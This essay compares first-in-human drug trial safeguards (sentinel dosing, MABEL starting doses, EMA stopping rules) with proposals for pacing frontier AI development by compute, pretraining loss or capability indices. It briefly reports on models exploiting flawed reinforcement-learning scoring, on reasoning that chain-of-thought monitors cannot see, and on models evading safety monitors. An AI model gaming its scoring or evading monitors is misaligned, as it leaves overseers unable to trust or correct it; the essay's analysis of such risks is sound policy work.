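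| Case | Time from first dose to severe illness | Time from last dose | Wait that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 4D, 28-day course | About 19 weeks | About 15 weeks | Four months after the course ended |
| First severe case in the 1993 trial | About 13 weeks | 17 days | Just over three months between the first patients and the rest |
| First man ill in Rennes | 5 days | Less than a day | About a week between the first volunteer and the rest |

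If one or two men in Rennes had started a week before the others, the trial would probably have harmed one or two people instead of five. Letting them finish all ten days before the others started would have been safer still, and would have added less than two weeks to a trial that had already been running for six months.

The fialuridine investigators waited long enough to see the warning. The 28-day trial included six months of follow-up, and patient 4D died more than two months before the next trial began. They could not have learned by waiting longer whether the drug or the operation had killed him. Treating two or three patients for the full 24 weeks before enrolling the rest could have answered that question, but would have added about half a year.

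## How the rules for first-in-human trials changed after 2006 and 2016

Regulators had authorised both the TGN1412 trial and the Rennes trial. After each disaster, experts asked which parts of the plan should not have been approved, and European regulators changed their advice to companies that run such trials.

### The British reports

The British health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, asked Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine at Sheffield University, to lead an expert group on the TGN1412 trial at Northwick Park. The group made 22 recommendations, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. It said that staff in similar trials should give the first dose to one person and leave enough time for a reaction to develop, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The group also suggested testing some drugs in patients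 instead of healthy volunteers.

The final report came out on 7 December 2006. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) highlights cautious dosing, sharing information, and giving regulators access to independent experts. Applied Clinical Trials adds that the experts should advise before anyone approves a trial of a high-risk drug, and that the shared information should include unpublished trials and their adverse reactions. Independent advice might have helped in 2006, when the official reviewers did not question the ten-minute interval.

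The Royal Statistical Society set up its own group of senior statisticians, with an immunologist, clinicians and statisticians from the drug industry. The group's report covered the statistical side of trial design and was meant to complement Duff's.

### The European guideline

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it after the death in Rennes. The revision took effect on 1 February 2018, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017). EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) explains that trials had changed since the first version. Companies used to test single and repeated doses in separate trials, but now often combine these parts under one protocol, as Biotrial did in Rennes. This gives the people running the trial less time to study one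 set of results before starting the next part.

The guideline is not law, and the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) can depart from much of it by giving a scientific reason.

### MABEL step by step

MABEL, the minimal anticipated biological effect level, is the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any effect in people. A starting dose based on the NOAEL depends on how much of the drug animals tolerated. A MABEL calculation depends on how little of it makes human cells respond:

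1. Researchers add the drug to human cells at many concentrations and measure what happens, such as binding, cell activation or the release of cytokines.
2. They choose a sensitive and relevant test and take a point near the bottom of its curve. This may be the lowest concentration with a detectable effect, or the EC10, which produces 10 per cent of the maximum effect.
3. They estimate the dose that would produce this concentration in a person.
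4. They allow for uncertainty and compare the result with the dose based on the NOAEL. *Beyond Body Weight* recommends starting at the lower of the two.

*An approved in vitro approach to preclinical safety and efficacy evaluation* gives an example of the second step for ImmTAC-gp100, a cancer drug that directs T cells against tumour cells. The drug killed the most tumour cells at 100 to 1,000 picomolar, but the researchers detected an effect at 1 picomolar and used that concentration as the MABEL. Above 1,000 picomolar, the drug also began to kill cells that lacked its target, which gave them an upper limit.

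For the third step, researchers need to know the drug's clearance, the volume of plasma that the body clears of the drug in a given time. A simple model is

dose = C × CL × τ

where C is the chosen concentration, CL is clearance and τ is the time between doses. The dose replaces what the body removes before the next one. Nobody has measured clearance in people yet, so researchers usually scale it up from monkeys:

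CL(human) = CL(monkey) × (human weight ÷ monkey weight)^b

With a 3 kg monkey, a 70 kg person and *b* = 0.85, human clearance is about 14.5 times the monkey's. With a 60 kg person and *b* = 0.75, it is about 9.5 times. The first set of assumptions therefore gives a starting dose about 50 per cent higher than the second.

ERY974, another cancer drug, is a bispecific antibody that binds a T cell and a tumour cell at once. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports starting doses of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram from the MABEL calculation and 3.2 from the NOAEL. The developers started at 3 nanograms per kilogram. They could not safely have followed the rule of thumb Sims suggested for drugs like TGN1412, to bind fewer than 10 per cent of the receptors. Binding 10 per cent of the drug's target on tumour cells took a concentration about 300 times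 the EC10 for killing those cells, and binding 10 per cent of its target on T cells took about 40,000 times the EC10.

A MABEL is reliable only if the test used to set it detects the drug's effects. The usual blood test showed almost no response to TGN1412, so a MABEL based on it would have been much too high. Rodney Prell of Genentech described a similar problem at a 2016 workshop (transcript in AACR, 2016). Genentech's antibody against OX40, a receptor that stimulates T cells, released no cytokines from human blood cells. The company instead used mice with tumours, in which a similar antibody had no effect at 0.01 mg/kg and some effect at 0.1 mg/kg. It scaled the higher dose to a human dose of about 0.2 mg. Another panellist objected that a different type of antibody or a different mouse tumour would have given a different result.

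EMA says the starting dose for healthy volunteers should be below the dose expected to be pharmacologically active, unless the sponsor has a strong scientific reason to go higher. It doesn't insist on MABEL for every drug, but the reason to start from the MABEL is stronger when the sponsor knows less about the target or about how well the animal results apply to people.

### Waiting and stopping

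EMA expects sentinel dosing in every cohort, whether the volunteers take one dose or several. One person receives the drug while the others wait. If the trial uses a placebo, a second person can receive it at the same time. This avoids a risk that sentinel dosing would have carried at Northwick Park, where a lone first volunteer could have received only the salt-water placebo. The guideline sets no minimum number of hours because the right wait depends on how long the drug stays in the body and keeps acting.

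The rule protects less well against harm that builds up over repeated doses, because it describes giving one volunteer only a single dose ahead of the others. If the first man to fall ill in Rennes had started a day before the others, the other five would each have taken four doses by the time he went to hospital. The guideline leaves the sponsor to decide whether to use the much longer interval needed to prevent this.

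Between cohorts, the team reviews all the data so far, including late effects in earlier cohorts. EMA gives an example: if a protocol requires 48 hours of safety data and a volunteer has a serious adverse event on the seventh day, that event should still count in later decisions. The protocol also has to state the largest permitted dose increase and the maximum number of cohorts. Steps should be smaller where the effect rises steeply with dose, or where doctors might not notice harm before it becomes irreversible.

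For healthy volunteers, dosing must stop at once after either of these:

- one serious adverse reaction that the drug may have caused
- severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same cohort, even if they affect different organs

These thresholds are lower than the vamorolone trial's, and the first would have applied in Rennes. A volunteer's admission to hospital counts as a serious event, so unless the doctors had ruled out the drug as the cause that night, the other men would not have received their sixth dose the next morning.

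At Northwick Park, stopping rules might have taken longer to trigger, because staff could have mistaken the early headaches and back pain for common complaints. The EMA suggests that sponsors also consider stopping when several moderate reactions appear together. If a dose triggers a stopping rule for escalation, the team cannot give that dose to another cohort, but it can try a lower one.

### A ceiling on exposure

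Before 2016, a team could keep raising the dose for as long as the volunteers stayed well. Under the revised guideline, the team should set a maximum exposure in advance for each part of the trial. The limit applies to the amount of drug in the blood, so it still works if one person absorbs far more than another. The team has to compare the limit with the highest exposure in any individual, because an average could hide one person's high exposure.

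For healthy volunteers, the dose ceiling should normally lie within the range in which the drug has its intended effect. EMA tells sponsors to consider the dose at which the drug fully blocks or activates its target, beyond which a higher dose should bring no further benefit. Sponsors can go higher if they have a good scientific reason. Searching for the maximum tolerated dose, as cancer trials do, is inappropriate in healthy people. Under these rules, Biotrial would have had to justify in advance the repeated doses it gave in Rennes, which were far above those that already blocked FAAH completely.

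The guideline also recommends starting repeated doses only after single doses have produced the exposure that the team expects from repeated dosing. This would catch a drug that accumulates in the blood, but could miss one that accumulates in the brain while its blood level stays steady.

### Who decides between cohorts

The protocol has to state who makes each decision. The usual division in Europe is:

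| Who | What they see | What they can stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Their own symptoms and what staff have told them | Their own participation |
| Investigator, the doctor in charge at the site | Every volunteer, usually without knowing who received placebo | Dosing at that site |
| Sponsor | Results from the trial, the animal studies and any related trials | The whole trial |
| Safety review committee | The accumulated results from all cohorts | The next step, if the protocol gives it that power |
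| Ethics committee | The protocol, major changes and reports of unexpected serious reactions | Depends on national law |
| Regulator | The full application, major changes and the same reports | The whole trial |

The ethics committee and regulator make their main decision before the first dose. After that, the investigator, sponsor and safety review committee usually decide whether to continue, within limits the regulator has already approved. The safety review committee's conclusions must be in writing before the trial moves on, whereas the G650 crew decided on their last take-off in less than a minute.

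The EMA requires a "substantial amendment", which the regulator and the ethics committee must approve, before a team can exceed the maximum exposure, depart from the planned escalation or shorten the review between cohorts. Restarting after a stop also requires an amendment unless the protocol already describes the conditions for restarting. The protocol can also let the team lengthen reviews without an amendment when new data raise questions.

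The EMA guideline is weakest on independence. EMA asks sponsors only to consider including outside experts on the safety review committee, so a committee made up entirely of people working on the trial can satisfy the guideline. The sponsor also makes the first assessment of how uncertain the drug's effects are, and the waits and limits depend on that assessment. France tightened its own rules after the accident, including those for safety reporting and the authorisation of trial sites, according to Pink Sheet's *Better Risk Assessment And Dose Determination Key To EMA's Plans*.

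### What a low starting dose costs

A very low starting dose is a drawback for participants with cancer, who may not have time to spend on a dose that does nothing. In 2016, FDA toxicologists reviewed trials of drugs that activate the immune system. For 44 per cent of the antibodies they reviewed, the starting dose was at least a hundred times lower than a dose that patients later received safely.

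Suppose a trial starts at one hundredth of a useful dose and triples the dose each time. The first five cohorts receive less than the useful dose. With three patients in each cohort and a four-week wait after each, 15 patients are treated over about five months before anyone receives a useful dose.

Atezolizumab, a Genentech antibody, had a larger gap. It blocks PD-L1, a molecule that tumours use to restrain T cells. Genentech first proposed a starting dose based on the NOAEL, which it estimated would saturate the target in the blood for two months. The company and the FDA settled on 0.01 mg/kg, or about 0.7 mg for a 70 kg person. By the time of the AACR workshop, the dose in use was 1,200 mg, around 1,700 times higher, which would take seven threefold increases to reach. To limit the number of patients given very low doses, the FDA let Genentech treat only one patient at each of the first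 dose levels.

Prell argued that developers of such drugs should rely less on receptor occupancy in the blood, because the drug has to work inside the tumour. An FDA scientist at the workshop agreed that saturating doses of most antibodies of this kind had been quite safe. The exceptions included some antibodies modified to bind more strongly to other immune cells.

Haleh Saber, an FDA toxicologist, tested another way to start higher. In preliminary results, Saber (2023), in *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection*, compared the simple clearance model with human data from closely related drugs. For three approved antibodies, the second method gives these starting doses after a tenfold safety margin:

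| Antibody | Recommended dose | Start from simple model | Start from related drug | Threefold steps to recommended dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab | 200 mg | 0.26 mg | 16 mg | About 6, or 2 with related data |
| Cemiplimab | 350 mg | 0.05 mg | 17 mg | About 8, or 3 |
| Atezolizumab | 840 mg | 0.02 mg | 7 mg | About 10, or 4 |

Doses below the recommended one can also work, so these figures overstate how long patients would go without an effective treatment. But that time could still be shortened considerably. Amgen used clinical experience with similar drugs to choose the first dose of its antibody AMG 404, and its trial needed only three escalation cohorts.

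Other proposals also match the method for choosing a starting dose to the drug. HESI's *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL* offers a decision tree for choosing between MABEL, the pharmacologically active dose and the NOAEL. *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* (Jessen, Cornwell and colleagues, 2023) suggests that, for conventional small-molecule cancer drugs, a different calculation based on the NOAEL can be safe and shorten the search for a dose.

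### Why some drugs still need one

The FDA's analyses also show the danger of relaxing the rules for every immune drug. Standard calculations from animal toxicity would have given unsafe starting doses for several antibodies in the 2016 review. In a second review, of 17 bispecific drugs that bind CD3, a molecule on T cells, calculations from receptor occupancy or the NOAEL gave starting doses close to or above the highest that patients could tolerate, but a starting dose that produced 10 to 30 per cent of the drug's maximum activity in laboratory tests was acceptable.

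Saber later found the same difference between types of drug. The simple model gave safe starting doses for all 14 ordinary antibodies, 150 to 36,000 times lower than doses people had received. For the CD3 drugs, 43 per cent of its results were unsafe or borderline, mostly because the calculation averaged laboratory tests regardless of whether they were relevant. One drug's starting dose came out as unsafe when *b*, an assumption about monkeys, was 0.85 and safe when it was 0.75.

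Patients often tolerate CD3 drugs better when doctors raise each patient's dose gradually. But the FDA reviewers warned that a dose reached this way may be unsafe for someone who hasn't already had the smaller doses. The next patient therefore has to go through the same steps.

The case for caution is simpler for healthy volunteers, because they gain nothing medically from a higher dose. Portolano Cavallo's *EMA publishes the revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* notes that participants have very rarely suffered serious harm, but when it does occur, it can affect most of a group. TGN1412 put all six men who received it in intensive care, and most of the last group in Rennes died or suffered brain damage. Sentinel dosing and a low first dose can make such trials less harmful, even though the average risk is already low.

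Such disasters are also so rare that it is hard to tell whether the new rules work. Even if the rules did nothing and disasters kept happening twice a decade on average, there would be a 14 per cent chance of a decade without one.

### Replacing animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce or replace animal testing, beginning with antibodies. It encouraged companies to submit results from computer models, human cells and organoids (small lab-grown versions of human organs). Congress had confirmed in 2022 that developers could use such methods to support an application for a human trial, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*.

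That December, the FDA proposed dropping six-month monkey studies for antibodies that bind a single target. Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance to reduce primate testing for certain antibodies* reports that companies could instead combine a three-month animal study with what they know about similar antibodies, and sometimes skip even the shorter study. A rule of 21 September 2026 replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in the regulations. The FDA also published 25 examples of the new methods in use. It did not ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that experts who reviewed the plan's first year thought it had already had an effect, but expected it would be difficult to use the methods more widely and get other countries to accept them.

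Monkey studies may not reliably predict how immune drugs will affect people. Alan Korman of Bristol-Myers Squibb told the AACR workshop that such studies had generally failed to predict the side effects of the company's antibodies. One antibody, against a receptor called CD137, had caused no toxicity in monkeys but was among the most toxic that doctors had seen in patients.

Mice with human immune cells might be better test animals. Kristina Howard and colleagues at the FDA gave such mice nivolumab, an approved cancer antibody, and found inflamed lungs in every dose group. The low-dose mice often had the worst damage, apparently because they lived longest and it had the most time to develop. Some mice with badly damaged lungs still ran about and ate normally, so the researchers found the damage only by examining the tissue.

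Without monkey toxicity studies, a starting dose depends mainly on tests of human cells and an estimate of how much drug will reach the blood. That estimate has usually come from monkey data too. Saber also calculated starting doses for eight approved antibodies using human clearance data from a related drug, and the results differed from the monkey-based doses by a factor of about three at most. For antibodies like these, human data could probably replace monkey data. But Saber could not find enough closely related CD3 drugs to repeat the comparison. The developer of a new CD3 drug has no similar drug to take clearance data from, and may not learn how quickly people clear the new drug until the first volunteer receives it.

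## What AI developers would raise in steps: compute, pretraining loss or tested capability

A doctor running a drug trial knows the dose before anyone takes it, and a flutter team can calculate the dynamic pressure at its next test point. AI developers have not agreed on a comparable quantity. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text. Later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers could therefore measure the computation they use, how well the model predicts text after pretraining, or how well the finished model does on tests. Which of two models is the larger step can depend on the measure they choose.

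### Training compute

Lawmakers chose computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a Californian law of 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the figure for pretraining before they start:

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when training corrects it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold.

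*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this suited regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier runs, also roughly predict how capable a model will be from the size of its training run. Regulators could therefore anticipate a large step and prepare for it.

That worked as long as most progress came from larger runs. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, below both thresholds. Something like this has happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's releases with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes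 that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of the computation used had been far higher. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have missed these models.

Training after pretraining further weakens the link between compute and capability. A law can count the operations used for reinforcement learning, but they don't add the same ability as an equal number used for pretraining, so the total predicts capability less well than it used to. Many models also do better when they get more computation for each question, which doesn't count as training. Compute is still an easy way to decide which developers to look at, but it is a poor measure of how far a new model goes beyond the last one.

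### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposes that developers instead compare their models by pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

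L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their negative natural logs are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss L is the average, 1.03. The formula e^−L converts the loss back into the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

The text has to be new to the model, because a model that had memorised it would look cleverer than it was. OpenAI uses its own private code. Staff quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* call this code their best test of the kind, and joke that a model is its loss on the company's codebase. The following losses come from OpenAI's series, with the typical probabilities calculated from them:

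| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Between GPT-3.5 and models that do original mathematics, the typical probability rose by only ten percentage points.

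Pachocki thinks loss deserves this role because developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of text. Loss would also stay usable if AI systems took over much of the research. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

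His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the method in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki (2026) had warned in September, in *An Alien Mind*, that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, partly because better pretraining was making models much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning. If so, pretraining loss tracks one hazard quite directly, because each fall in loss lets a model do more that the monitor can't see.

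The condition for moving up a step is also stricter than in a drug trial. A trial committee raises the dose if the last cohort stayed well. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would need better instruments before going further, even if the model had behaved well at the limit.

They may not have long to build them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the first rate and less than five months at the second.

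Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects some of this acceleration is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The post says the shape of the curve is probably not an accident. But it also says that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while OpenAI's models improved a great deal, which is awkward for the proposal.

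### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the data and added Anthropic's own loss curve, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on a capability index, a single number that combines results from many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

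| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a pretraining loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

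The table supports Pachocki more than it first appears to. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that produced o1 and o3, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of the gain from better pretraining alone, which is ten points. Going from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points. Better pretraining and reinforcement learning on reasoning both raise capability, but a limit on pretraining loss would restrict only the first.

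According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training methods to make the loss figure worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, the model's loss is infinite however capable it may be. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and try training the model further to bring out abilities that a company had hidden.

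Even honestly reported losses are hard to compare, because laboratories split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and the logarithms add up to 1,200 for each. If one laboratory splits the file into 1,600 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses are 0.75 and 0.67, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim, who raised the problem, says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Defenders of the proposal replied that the adjustment is not hard, which seems right, since dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The laboratories also test on different private code, so for now only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

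Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a rule limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from scores can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks in which models practise), and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The objection is a good argument against limiting loss alone, but it is the weakest of the three as an argument against any limit at all, since a second limit could cover reinforcement learning.

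A limit could also lead to a large step later. Anthropic points out that laboratories could use the wait to find better ways to train models, as Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Once the limit rose, the first new run would use all those improvements at once. Larsen and colleagues share this worry and would like to restrict the build-up of unused algorithms too. They still favour Pachocki's limit as it stands, because it would slow development and provide a basis for later rules.

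### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan's main concern is that AI systems might build ever more capable successors without human oversight. He would keep publishing pretraining loss but add three measures: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two relate more directly to this hazard than any general score does, since a model could be very good at chemistry but no better than its predecessor at evading monitors.

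He also proposes that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories to check figures for models the public never sees. Faisal adds that the measures could support a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which laboratories would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Pachocki's November essay includes no outside checks. His September essay did suggest that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

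### How a capability index works

A single test soon stops being useful as models approach its maximum score. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent.

The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this by combining many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows

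score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. With α equal to 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, a model one unit above it scores 73 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model's capability can then be estimated from any subset of the tests.

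Kaplan's figures come from Anthropic's version, which relies mostly on the company's own tests, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) lists the best public model at 179.4 and an internal Anthropic model at 186.3 on Anthropic's version, a gap that outsiders could not have measured.

The uncertainty in the index is also about as large as some of the steps it measures. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 (range 156.1 to 161.2) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). If developers had agreed to stop at 160, either model could have been above or below that limit.

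### Scales without equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that nobody has shown that one point of AI capability is the same amount of improvement anywhere on its scale. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50 per cent better.

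The capability index has this problem too, because its units depend on the assumed curve. If three models score 50, 88 and 98 per cent on one test, the two gaps between them are equal on Epoch's curve. On a curve based on the normal distribution, which has a similar shape, the second gap is about a fifth smaller than the first. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. He worries more that people design new tests to separate current models, so steady progress on the index may partly reflect how quickly the tests get harder.

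Other scales have the same problem. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Lewis calculates that if equal increases in time horizon meant equal gains in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it. He compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

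This matters less for a limit, because developers can agree not to exceed a certain score as long as the scale puts models in roughly the right order. Rules about step size need more than the right order, because a ten-point step that was safe at 150 may not be safe at 180. Milligrams have the same weakness. In the TGN1412 trial, the first 0.1 mg/kg bound most of the receptors, and the next 15.9 mg/kg would have added little binding. But pharmacologists had a formula that related dose to binding, and could have used it to choose the steps.

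### Which abilities appear at which loss

No such formula relates loss to particular abilities. When OpenAI published its series, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki says he doesn't know what new capabilities will appear in the next window, and thinks that developers may not be testing for them yet.

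In the early 2020s, some researchers reported that abilities such as arithmetic appeared suddenly as models grew, and others replied that the scoring often created the jump. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, p⁵ rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. So a task that needs every step to be right can become possible quite abruptly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. A developer can't tell from this at what pretraining loss that will happen.

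### Dose, receptor occupancy and effect

Training compute is the closest measure to dose, because developers choose it and can state it exactly without knowing its effects. Pretraining loss is closer to receptor occupancy, because it measures an intermediate effect of the input. Scaling laws predict loss from compute, much as the binding formula predicts occupancy from a drug's concentration. A capability index resembles the response to the drug, such as the cytokine levels in the blood of the men at Northwick Park.

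Compute is not fully comparable to dose, because a milligram of a drug is equally potent in every cohort, while each computing operation becomes more effective as algorithms improve. It is as if a manufacturer strengthened the drug between cohorts without changing the label.

Occupancy also has a known maximum of 100 per cent, whereas nobody knows how low loss can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44 per cent of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only 15 per cent if it is 0.30. Pachocki lists this unknown minimum among the challenges for his proposal.

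Reinforcement learning has no counterpart in an ordinary first-in-human trial. It acts like a second drug that makes every occupied receptor respond more strongly, so limiting occupancy would not limit the effect. A capability index would measure the combined effect, but only after training. The cytokine results at Northwick Park also came after all six men had received the drug. Unlike a trial team, however, an AI developer can still withhold a model after testing it.

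## How often AI models are tested and how large the steps between them are

A capability index shows how far a developer has gone only when somebody runs the tests. In a drug trial, the natural time for the committee to check is after each cohort. An AI model gets more capable throughout its training and whenever its developer improves the tools around it, so developers have to choose when to test. They also need to leave a margin below any dangerous level, because the model may keep improving until the next test.

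### Fourfold steps and a sixfold margin

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability that would require stronger safeguards before the company went further. The policy called for Anthropic to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double.

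Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that its warning tests would be triggered at a sixth of the effective compute that a dangerous ability required. Suppose that the ability appears at 600 units and the warning sign at 100. Testing at 99 units would miss the warning sign, and the next round, at four times that compute (396 units), would detect it. Effective compute could then grow by another factor of about 1.5 before reaching 600, which gives staff time to run the tests. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the fourfold increase would take about seven months and the remaining increase about two.

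The rule for multiplied doses also applies here. A fourfold step fits inside a sixfold margin, but two steps make a sixteenfold increase, so a single missed or misread test would be enough to exceed the margin. The sixfold figure was also a guess, because nobody knew how much effective compute a dangerous ability would take.

### How the rules loosened

The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept the fourfold step but allowed six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques instead of three, because Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This version also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of whether a model would get much better before the next round of tests. Version 3, in February 2026, moved the main assessment into risk reports, due every three to six months. The version in force since July 2026 still relies on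 these reports, with external review.

Developers face a trade-off between testing models often and testing them well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* that automated tests are quick but often give limited insight. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task give better evidence but take longer. Tests run early in training may also be poor predictors of what a model will do after fine-tuning.

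In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In later versions, it promises regular tests, with alert thresholds meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round. OpenAI's 2023 framework had the smallest step, a doubling of effective compute, but OpenAI dropped that figure in its 2025 revision and tied testing to new models and significant changes.

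All three companies therefore started with a number and later relied more on judgement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and they want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Reinforcement learning was making compute a worse guide to capability, which was a decent reason to give up fixed multiples of compute. It justified stating the margin in a different unit, but the three companies mostly stopped stating one at all.

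### The size of a real step

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, its capability index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. This put the model about five months ahead of the trend. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, the index rose by about 8 points between the two models, an increase that would have taken about seven months at the earlier rate.

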